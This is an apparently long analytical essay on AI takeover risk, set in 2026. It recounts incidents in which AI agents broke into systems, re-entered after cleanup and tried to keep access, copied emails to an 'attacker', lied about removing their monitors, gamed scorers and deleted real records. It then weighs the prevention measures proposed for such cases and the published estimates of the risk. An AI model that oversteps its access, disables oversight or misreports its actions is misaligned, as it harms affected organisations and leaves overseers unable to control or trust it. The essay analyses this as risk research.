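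After the store crashed on 4 July, staff discovered that agents had administrator control of it. The staff took the store offline, removed the shared password, blocked the weaknesses they had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. By the end of 8 July the agents had a new way to send messages and were back on the internet. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

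Hugging Face noticed the break-in to its systems within five days of the main attack and announced it on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data were affected. On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool detected suspicious activity inside OpenAI's network, and on 20 July the company connected this activity with the break-in. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

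OpenAI got an alert 8 days after 11 July and realised a day later that its own agents were responsible. That was 12 days after the agents got back onto the internet on 8 July, and 73 days after the first attempt in May. In Greenblatt's scenario, 73 days would produce roughly as much progress as ten months to a year at the ordinary pace.

Hindustan Times reports that Stuart Russell has asked when somebody should have known that the agents had left. Going by OpenAI's dates, a reasonable answer is around 26 May, eight weeks before the company made the connection. METR could not check how OpenAI detected and handled the incident because this was outside the scope of its investigation.

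A separate intrusion set off the alarm on 19 July. Agents running on another unreleased model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in the software store, and used them to become administrators again. They then gained full control of a computer cluster in OpenAI's cloud. Staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and shut off 311 places where they had exchanged messages. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down everything running on the research model's family, but on 29 July it found one more version still running.

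If people miss something while cleaning up after one failure, the next AI system may start with an advantage that the previous one had to gain for itself. This is a problem for the warning-shot argument, which assumes that people return to a safe position between failures.

### Two readings of the incident

Christiano thinks the agents went through nearly all the steps of a takeover attempt without the ambition to take over, which would make the incident a near miss. Inc. Russia reports that he sees the main question as whether developers can recognise dangerous behaviour and intervene before the consequences become irreversible. In July, developers recognised it too late to intervene in the attack. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde* (2026), he also said the risk remains exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

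The opposing reading is that the incident was a security failure that did little harm and that people dealt with. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved fairly cautiously. OpenAI says that its customers' data were unaffected and that the test ran without its usual protections. It later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for its products, and found that these could reduce the models' tendency to attack computer systems outside the task more than a hundredfold. It also found that a second AI model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run OpenAI checked. These last two results are preliminary and come from OpenAI itself, but they suggest that fairly ordinary precautions would have made the attack much less likely.

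The milder reading seems right about the agents' motives and the harm, but it is less convincing about people's ability to contain an attack. The agents gained wide access in less than 13 hours, while OpenAI took 8 days to get its alert. Agents trying to keep what they had taken would have had more than a week to hide copies of their tools, open new accounts and find other computers to run on. We don't know how well they would have done, because the agents in this incident didn't try to do this.

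What happened gives Korman's view some support. There was a warning, another company noticed the break-in first, and OpenAI stopped training and running the research model on 25 July. Pauses and new rules followed. The warnings in May and June had led to much less. The large response came only after a public attack on another company, which suggests that people react to harm they can see and may not react to signs that harm is coming.

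### Other incidents of 2026

From 24 May, OpenAI agents also wrote to a public wiki, where they used "heartbeat" pages to help work out when their sessions were about to end. According to SiliconANGLE, a wiki moderator noticed the pages in June and began deleting them, and backup pages then appeared. The editing stopped on 22 June, a day after visitors from OpenAI's network first looked at the site. OpenAI said it had treated the behaviour as a matter for research, not for its security staff.

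Also in June, an OpenAI agent reportedly got into non-public data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Denar's *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор* reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a forensic inquiry into whether other government systems were affected. The case became public only in September. Days later, OpenAI said it had notified dozens of institutions about unwanted activity on their websites, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI уведомява*. Most of this activity was minor, and the information on the government sites was public, although data from the US Securities and Exchange Commission ended up on another website.

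Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September, all in tests that it had connected to the internet by mistake. In one, Opus 4.7 deleted a real business's records. In another, Hindustan Times reports, an early version of Opus 4.6 read a person's private information in an outside system after its attempts to abort failed. In the third, an internal research model broke into unrelated accounts and then backed off. In the fourth, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, which real systems installed.

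The email scripts that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November came from a training run on 17 October. *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the agent's task was to write a document about health and fitness. After software replaced its earlier work with an accurate summary, the agent began looking for a program about car expenses that nobody had mentioned. It then wrote scripts to copy emails to a recipient that it called "attacker" in its reasoning. The agent looked up its original task, saw that it had nothing to do with email, and dismissed this as an oddity of the test environment. OpenAI found eight similar cases in the same run.

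| Incident | Time to detection | Who detected it | Was the harm reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, 11–13 July | At most 5 days at Hugging Face; 8 days to an alert at OpenAI | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | The agents lost their access, but nobody can undo the copying of private data |
| Intrusion into OpenAI's cloud, 19 July | Same day | OpenAI's monitoring tool | OpenAI removed the agents' access and began rebuilding the systems |
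| Messages on a public wiki, from 24 May | About 1 to 4 weeks | A moderator of the wiki | The moderator deleted pages, and the editing stopped |
| Medicare data, June | Unclear; public after about 3 months | Unclear | Unclear; Australia announced an inquiry |
| Anthropic's four test incidents | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear; one model deleted real records |
| Email scripts, 17 October | Unclear; public after 32 days | OpenAI's automated monitoring | There was no harm, as the scripts never ran |

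People outside the responsible company noticed two of these incidents before the company had dealt with them. This supports Korman's idea that someone else can raise the alarm. It also means OpenAI was relying partly on luck, since a victim with a weaker security team might not have noticed.

More cases are likely to appear. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that OpenAI has now notified over a hundred organisations and expects to spend months reviewing about 50 petabytes of data. Its CEO, Sam Altman, said in October that none of the incidents still to be disclosed was as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). If the review confirms this, it will be some evidence that small failures are much more common than large ones. However, agents were acting on other organisations'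 systems for months before anybody at OpenAI knew.

### Systems that hide better

None of the incidents in the table caused lasting, large-scale damage. This is good evidence that people can recover from mistakes by AI systems like those of 2026, but much weaker evidence about future systems. None of these agents could have defeated humanity, so their failures would have been recoverable whether Korman is right or Yudkowsky and Soares are. Tracking whether people detect each failure sooner than the last, and whether their fixes hold, could help decide between the two views. OpenAI caught the intrusion of 19 July on the same day, but its fixes from early July had worked only until the agents found another route.

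Most of the agents also made little effort to hide their actions from people. METR found small amounts of tampering in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, but the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. The agents wrote openly in their reasoning about how they planned to deceive the scorer, which made it much easier to work out afterwards what they had done.

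Investigators may not have this advantage for long. OpenAI president Greg Brockman expects that monitoring a model's written reasoning may become less effective as models do more of their thinking without writing it out, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Denar reports that David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who used to lead a team at Anthropic, told Science Focus that models could become much better at concealing their activity within 6 to 12 months.

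In October, two OpenAI agents disabled safety monitoring. On 3 October, one that had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app took this as permission to switch off alerts meant for the security team. Three days later, another removed its own monitor while copying code, then told a programmer that it had not. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or tend to evade monitoring. Under either explanation, disabling the monitoring leaves an agent unwatched.

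Known incidents are a biased sample. Suppose agents overstep their limits clumsily 100 times and carefully 10 times, and monitoring catches 90% of the clumsy cases but only 10% of the careful ones. Investigators would see 90 clumsy cases and one careful one, and conclude that about 1% of cases were careful, when the true figure was about 9%. If the careful agents got better at hiding, known incidents would fall slightly, and people might mistake this for progress.

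The public sees an even narrower selection of incidents. METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 from public sources. Of these, 21 come from documents that Anthropic published about its models, and 3 come from an OpenAI blog post. A company that looked less carefully for incidents, or published fewer of them, would seem safer.

Warnings should therefore help much more against hurried systems than against patient ones. In the earlier example, 60% of attempts were hurried and 40% were patient, and W was 0.38. If people learned enough from early failures to cut the hurried systems' chance of winning from 10% to 2%, but learned nothing useful about the patient ones, whose chance was 80%, W would fall only to 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.8, or about 0.33. If they also learned enough to halve the patient systems' chance, W would be about 0.17. Anyone who bases a low estimate on warning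 shots has to explain how defences built after clumsy attacks would work against a system that had avoided giving any warning.

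## How hard prevention would be

Defences that people build after a failure come too late if the first serious takeover attempt succeeds, so how easily a takeover could be averted depends on what people do beforehand. Some precautions are technically very simple. A company needs no technical skill to refrain from training a dangerous model, but it may find this extremely hard to do if its competitors keep going.

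### What "easy" measures

A precaution may be easy because it takes little money or time. For an AI company, delay often matters more than expense, since a few months can decide who has the best model. A precaution may also be easy because few people have to agree to it. If six companies each have a 95% chance of adopting a safety rule, independently of each other, the chance that all six adopt it is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. With twenty companies, it is about 36%.

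The difficulty of prevention also depends on how many failures are tolerable. Seat belts save lives even if one driver in ten never wears one, but a single AI system may be enough for a takeover. Suppose ten developers each build a system that has a 20% chance of wanting control, and the chances are independent. The chance that at least one system wants control is about 89%. If all ten developers adopt a training method that cuts each system's chance to 1%, the overall chance falls to about 10%. If nine adopt it and one refuses, the overall chance is about 27%, mostly because of the one that refused.

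### The main measures

The table lists the main proposals. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who copies them has the model.

| Measure | Factor it lowers | Who must act | Main cost | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training for intended aims | M | Every developer of capable AI | Researchers and computing power | It reduces many known failures, but nobody has shown that it works on AI whose work people can't check |
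| Testing and monitoring | M, if developers fix or scrap a bad model; W, if they catch an attempt early | Developers and outside evaluators | Staff, delay and access to trade secrets | It has caught some incidents, often late, and models are getting harder to monitor |
| Security of model weights | W, and C for anyone who would steal a model | Developers and cloud companies | Slower research and separate computers | Companies have fixed many flaws, but there is no public proof that their defences would stop a determined state |
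| Limits on deployment | W | Developers or regulators | Lost sales | Companies have held models back, but can still use them internally |
| Coordinated slowdown | C in a given period, with more time to lower M and W | The leading companies, and probably the US and China | Later benefits, and a lost lead if somebody cheats | Single companies have paused, but not jointly |
| Ban on superintelligence | C | Nearly every country with enough chips and skill | Benefits postponed indefinitely, and enforcement | There is no such ban to learn from |

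Testing lowers a factor only if somebody acts on the results. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi writes that the major companies already test their models before release, and asks what would force them to hold back a model that did badly. He also thinks a company could game the written risk assessments that many proposals rely on. According to him, Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy a California law while keeping a separate policy of its own.

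Limits on deployment keep AI out of places where it could do the most damage, such as power grids and armies. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But a company that stops selling a model may keep using it for research, and Christiano thinks a system could become uncontrollable without leaving the data centre.

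Dario Amodei has proposed a law that would cover this gap. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Regulators could then block the training or internal use as well as the release.

### The case that alignment is easy

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. In *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued, as Patel later did, that developers have far more power over an AI than parents have over a child, since they can read and change every number inside it. Belrose and Pope also expected AI to learn human values early, before it was clever enough to deceive anyone, because these values are everywhere in the text it learns from.

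Their optimism has held up fairly well on everyday requests, where models do roughly what people ask most of the time. But developers can read every number in a model without knowing what the numbers mean, and they still struggle to tell why a model did something. The argument about values has held up less well because, like Grace's, it applies to models that learn mainly by imitating people.

Holden Karnofsky's *Success without dignity* (2023) suggests that fairly basic measures might keep the first AI systems of roughly human ability behaving as intended. Developers could grade the systems accurately, tempt them to misbehave and train against any misbehavior that results, and have AI systems check each other. Huge numbers of these systems could then work on safety and find better methods for aligning their stronger successors, so nobody would need to know in advance how to align a superintelligence.

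Part of this story has come true. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that automated researchers (AI systems that do research) had mitigated all ten target failures in models. This result is probably the best evidence so far for Karnofsky's plan, and it would have seemed very optimistic in 2023.

Still, ten successes in ten tries are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Mitigating a failure also doesn't necessarily remove it. More importantly, people can only target failures they know about, so an aim that a model had hidden successfully would not be among the targets. The result suggests that fixing known problems is becoming easy, but it is much less informative about finding unknown ones.

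Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models do deceive and cheat, so researchers can study how that happens.

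This is a plausible argument for the value of time, but it assumes that a year or two of good work can mostly solve the problem. Zvi complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

### The case that alignment is hard

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, agrees that most current models are fairly well aligned, but argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that the difficult parts are still to come. People can judge much of what today's models produce, but they will have to supervise later systems whose work they can't check. Companies will also train models on long real-world tasks, where gaining power may help a model succeed. Good behaviour now is therefore only limited evidence of how later models will behave.

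Christiano takes a similar view of the remedies. In the first of his lectures, which he and Wiblin published, he called them "promising but partial". Wiblin adds in his summary that none can yet be counted on to work.

Monitoring is also getting harder. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they said that models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable, and that developers should have to solve this monitoring problem before passing the first of a series of capability thresholds.

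If AI systems do the safety research in Karnofsky's plan, people have to be able to tell whether that research is honest. This is a serious problem because the systems best able to do the research may be the ones whose reasoning people least understand. Other AI systems could check the research, but they might share the same faults if their training was similar.

Alignment also has to work for each new generation of models. If each generation has a 95% chance of being safe enough, the chance that ten in a row are safe enough is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Better methods could raise the 95% over time, while more capable models could lower it.

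Even a reliable safety method would help only where people used it. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that people can easily use techniques for building safe models to build unsafe ones. He cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. Nielsen is mainly worried about people using AI to cause destruction, which is not a takeover. But if somebody can cheaply train away a model's refusal to help with weapons, they may also be able to train away its respect for human control. Prevention would then depend on everyone who holds a powerful open model acting responsibly.

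Better theory might make the dispute easier to settle. AI companies have mostly improved their methods by trial and error. In *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before*, Irving argues that theoretical work has had too little attention and that AI could do much of it. Even a proof that one training method faces a fundamental obstacle would be useful, because it would give companies a specific reason to abandon that method or slow down.

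For now, the optimists seem right about known failures in current systems, and Hubinger seems right that this leaves the main problem unsolved. Alignment is therefore a poor reason to call a takeover easy to prevent, unless developers also have time to find out whether their methods work.

### Stolen weights

A company that wants more time has to keep its model from being stolen in the meantime. Christiano thinks leading AI companies' security is too weak for this. In the podcast remarks that Zvi quotes, he says that if a company built a very powerful system and delayed deploying it for safety reasons, there would be a good chance that the system or the techniques behind it would leak or be stolen. The company would then face a competitor with the same abilities and possibly less caution.

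Zvi worries more about model theft than about rivals catching up by their own efforts. He doubts anyone could protect a model from a hostile state while it runs on three large cloud services and a substantial fraction of the world's AI chips. He thinks a model that stays inside the company would be easier to protect, but still difficult.

Theft matters because a company can safely pause only while it is ahead, and a stolen model could end its lead. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A company with a nine-month lead could pause for nine months before a Chinese rival caught up. If there were a 50% chance that thieves took its model as soon as the pause began, it would have only four and a half months on average, and it might not know whether they had taken it.

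Anthropic says it trains sensitive models on highly restricted computing clusters (Daily Sabah, *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*) and has found and corrected more than 18,000 internal security problems (Diario TI). That number is hard to interpret, because there may be few problems left, or the company may have started with so many that plenty remain.

Security is politically easier than most other measures in one respect, which is that a company can do much of it without its competitors' agreement and has a selfish reason to do so, because the weights are among its most valuable property. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that there is a strong case for "building the brakes", or gaining the ability to slow down if stronger evidence of danger appears. Christiano would go further and slow down now, because he thinks companies need time to build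 the security that a longer slowdown would require.

### The pledges and pauses of 2026

Voluntary restraint by AI companies became harder to rely on in early 2026. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). If a company founded on concern about safety would not keep such a promise while its competitors continued, there is little reason to expect other companies to do so.

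The summer's incidents made companies more willing to pause training and halt releases. In August OpenAI announced it had paused some training for two weeks. In September an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models, as Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports. OpenAI says this had a "real competitive cost". On 28 September it also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

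These decisions were expensive, and no law required them. But OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when to restart, and it mostly acted after something had gone wrong.

In his September essay, Amodei proposed a more lasting arrangement. AI companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI followed. Zvi says neither has given evaluators full access, partly because companies have trade secrets to protect.

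On 29 September six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that calls for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord shows that rival companies can agree on wording, but agreeing to stop development would be much harder.

Anthropic then took a more substantial step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by then. The company is also moving more than 100 additional staff to safety work. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models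 more capable.

Six weeks is a long time in this industry, but a pause of that length would offset only part of the recent speedup in Anthropic's progress. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that speed, a year brings about 104 weeks' worth of progress at the old pace, or 92 if Anthropic stops all progress for six weeks. Anthropic is also continuing smaller-scale research, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

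Outsiders can't easily check even this much. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody would probably expose the company if it were lying. Embedded evaluators could give a better answer if they had the access that Amodei first described.

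Amodei also thinks the law should require much more than Anthropic does now. His proposed law would impose an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build its successors, about four to six times as long as Anthropic's own 14 days. He presents the company's measures as experiments and accepts that voluntary action is not enough.

### What a slowdown would cost

The cost to Anthropic may be smaller than it sounds. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors clearly didn't regard the delay as a disaster. But UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that a broker began recommending the shares and an MSCI index added the company on the same day, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay. The article also cites Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, who argues that a slower pace could help AI companies financially,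 since each generation of models costs much more to build than the last.

Other businesses would lose more from a slowdown. Fewer new models would mean fewer orders for the chip company Nvidia, whose head, Jensen Huang, rejects the idea that the industry needs to slow down.

The main harm to the public would be a longer wait for whatever good AI can do. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a ten-year ban would lead to a great many deaths that AI could have prevented, so it would not count as a modest effort.

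A slowdown could still allow many of those benefits. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, a deal between the US and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Economic growth would still be "roughly doubling every year", according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. The lost growth might therefore be easy to bear, though living through such rapid change might be harder.

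*An AI slowdown is better than a pause* also argues for a long slowdown, partly because its timing matters less than that of a pause, which wastes political support if it starts too early and is useless if it starts too late. The essay suggests using hardware that can detect whether a chip is training a model or only running one, but warns that a badly designed slowdown would carry many risks of its own.

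### Getting everyone to agree

Companies that say they want to slow down have a reason not to do so alone. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, gives the example of a company that thinks a fast transition to powerful AI has an 80% chance of going well if it leads the race, but only 60% if somebody else does. That company would expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely.

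The example also shows when a pause would make sense. Suppose a pause would raise the company's own figure from 80% to 90%, but with a chance q that a rival takes the lead. The chance of a good outcome is then 0.9 × (1 − q) + 0.6 × q, which is higher than 80% only if q is below one third. A six-week delay might easily meet that condition, while a two-year pause probably would not. If everyone paused together, q would be close to zero and the longer pause would be worthwhile too. But the head of each company may believe that theirs is the careful one.

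Irving told Reed that there are probably fewer than ten people whose agreement would be enough for a slowdown. They would include the heads of the AI companies, the leaders of a couple of countries and perhaps some others in China. Even so, if nine people each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, all nine would agree only about 13% of the time. Their choices would actually depend on each other, since most would agree only if they expected the others to. Irving finds that the company heads don't want to hear arguments for acting alone.

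An agreement among the companies may also break the laws against cartels, which can bar competitors from jointly deciding to produce less. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A law requiring a slowdown would solve this problem and also bind companies that don't want to slow down. OpenAI's November essay calls for common standards so that careful companies don't lose out, but UA.News points out that the essay doesn't explain what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

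Amodei's proposals include enforcement, but they are still only proposals. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* reports that President Trump has played down the need for his administration to check AI development, while accepting that some regulation is necessary. Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from smaller competitors. Amodei replies that the rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but he leaves a regulator to decide where the frontier begins.

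Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he thinks it is more realistic for the US to restrain its companies before China does the same, though people often assume the US has to wait. His reasons are that American voters want regulation whatever China does, and that a deal with China would be easier to reach once the US had a working system at home. He now regrets that almost nothing important happens in his scenario before that deal. The scenario also assumes that governments follow its advice, so it is better evidence that the plan could work than that anyone will adopt it.

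Amodei still considers stopping altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. As Zvi says, this is an objection to stopping without China, and Amodei has not said clearly whether he would support a halt that included everyone. His other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely, would apply even then.

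Support for slowing down extends beyond people who expect a takeover. Shapira reports in *AI alignment research could get us* that Stephen Casper is relatively unworried about human extinction from a rogue superintelligence but agrees that slower development would make the world safer. Casper's main concern is that a few companies will hold extreme power. Kokotajlo was encouraged by a petition in which about 1,000 employees of AI companies said that the government should be able to slow development and coordinate this with other countries.

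### In what sense prevention is easy

Prevention looks easy to afford. The leading developers are rich enough to pay for better security, more safety staff and delays of weeks or months, and in 2026 some of them did. If all of them acted early, they could probably reduce the risk considerably, and few people would notice the expense.

Prevention looks unlikely to happen without much effort. The companies moved mainly after frightening incidents, and they can still change their minds. The margin for error is also unclear, because nobody knows whether methods that work on today's models will work on systems that people can't check. The optimistic view would be much stronger if a law let regulators stop a training run and inspectors could confirm that it had stopped. Until something like that exists, "easy to avert" means that the companies and governments could easily prevent a takeover, and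 anyone who gives a low estimate of the risk must also assume that they will.

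## What published estimates say

People who publish estimates of AI risk rarely say how much preventive effort they assume, and most don't explain how they reached their number. Two works of philosophy do show their reasoning, so a reader who disagrees with one step can change it and see how much the estimate changes.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that misaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could realistically be. Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make plans and understand fairly accurately what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

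His argument has six premises, and the chance he gave each one assumes that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Chance | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
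| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's figures for the first four premises give about a 13.5% chance that AI causes a trillion dollars of damage, roughly that of six Hurricane Katrinas. Premise 5 is that such a failure would permanently disempower people, which he thought was 40% likely. Someone who accepts his other figures but shares Korman's confidence in recovery might put premise 5 at 10%, which lowers the final estimate to about 1.3%. At 80%, the final estimate would be about 10%.

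It is easy to count warning shots twice here. Carlsmith expected a good number of them before any trillion-dollar failure, and the chance that people would respond well to them is already one of his reasons for not giving premise 4 a higher probability. By the time premise 5 applies, people have had those warnings and not done enough about them, which makes the 10% estimate harder to defend than it first looks.

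Carlsmith's main doubt about premise 2 was that collections of specialised systems might do most of the work, leaving little need for AI that makes plans. Companies now sell agents, so little of that doubt remains. If premises 1 and 2 are certain and his other figures are unchanged, the product is 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 9.9%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022 but did not add new figures for the six premises to his report.

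On premise 3, he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment, and he thought pretending to be safe was a fairly specific behaviour. This is less reassuring now that Greenblatt and Christiano suspect that models recognise when they are being tested.

The relevant figure for takeover is the 5.4% after premise 5, since premise 6 only concerns how bad the loss of control would be. That figure covers hidden as well as overt takeover, because Carlsmith allowed that a misaligned system might gain power largely by peaceful means, such as providing valuable goods and services.

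He also didn't claim much precision. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask how humanity could survive. They describe four "survival stories":

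- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity

They compare these layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where a disaster has to pass through a hole in every slice. As with the four factors, the chance of destruction is found by multiplying the chances that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

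Cappelen and colleagues work this out for several imaginary people, who give each layer the following chances of working:

| Who | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
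| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist is nine times as confident in each layer as the pessimist, and the resulting risk is 6,561 times lower. Cappelen and colleagues also consider a hesitant pessimist who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of working. Their preprint gives the resulting risk as roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower end should be about 32% (0.75⁴).

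"AI Survival Stories" argues that the risk of AI destroying humanity is significant, say at least 5%, and that strong optimism is unreasonable. It considers four possible safeguards and finds serious problems with each. A technical plateau is doubtful because AI keeps improving, and a ban is doubtful because nobody in a race wants to be the one who stops. Alignment is difficult because powerful AI may compete with people for resources. Oversight would have to be almost perfectly reliable for as long as dangerous systems existed. To get the risk down to 5%, even someone who is 80% confident in a plateau or a ban would need to be 75% confident that alignment or oversight would work if neither happened, since 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

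That seems a fair challenge to anyone who calls the risk tiny. But Cappelen and colleagues are estimating something very different from an overt takeover. They consider a period of a few thousand years, over which a ban or a scientific barrier is much less likely to hold than over a few decades. They count extinction, near-extinction and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices. If AI systems held political control but left people a good deal of freedom in their private lives, they would count this as survival, whereas Christiano would call it a takeover. They also include destruction by any route, so the cause could be a terrorist using AI or a slow economic decline. Because their figures include events that are not takeovers and leave out some that are, they are not even an upper limit on the probability of an overt takeover.

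In a commentary on the paper, Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, doubts that one working layer is enough. She borrows Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, which are abrupt and come from agents with the means to cause a catastrophe, and accumulative risks, which build up as many connected systems become fragile. Her example of an accumulative risk is a financial crisis that no single bank causes, but in which years of falling cash reserves leave the whole system unable to absorb a shock. Even if scientific barriers stopped AI from ever becoming superintelligent, more ordinary AI spread through banks, armies and ministries could still weaken all of them.

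This is a good objection to using the four layers to estimate humanity's total risk. It matters less for overt takeover, which is among the most decisive risks. A technical plateau that kept AI too weak to win would prevent an overt takeover whatever else went wrong.

Vredenburgh also points out that the risk looks different depending on how many decisions one considers together. Each new system may add very little risk. If a hundred releases each carried an independent 0.1% chance of catastrophe, a regulator who judged them one at a time might approve them all, yet the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 9.5%.

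### How the arithmetic can mislead

Long chains of conditions tend to lower an estimate because people are reluctant to call any single step very likely. Someone who never goes above 90% for a step cannot get above about 53% for a chain of six steps, or about 12% for a chain of twenty, however strong the evidence. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple stage fallacy.

Carlsmith knew about the problem and redid the argument with three premises, giving them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is 4.6%, close to his original estimate. He also rewrote the premises as reasons why people would be fine, in case the gloomy wording had influenced him. These are sensible checks, but he deliberately kept the figures consistent with each other, so their agreement is weak evidence. An argument with fewer steps isn't necessarily better, because it can leave unstated some conditions that all have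 to hold.

A chain of conditions also leaves out catastrophes that happen in other ways, such as somebody deploying a dangerous system by accident, or building one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive to. Carlsmith therefore treated the product of his probabilities as a lower bound and would have added a percentage point or two.

The most serious mistake, I think it is fair to say of most such calculations, is hard to see in the formula.

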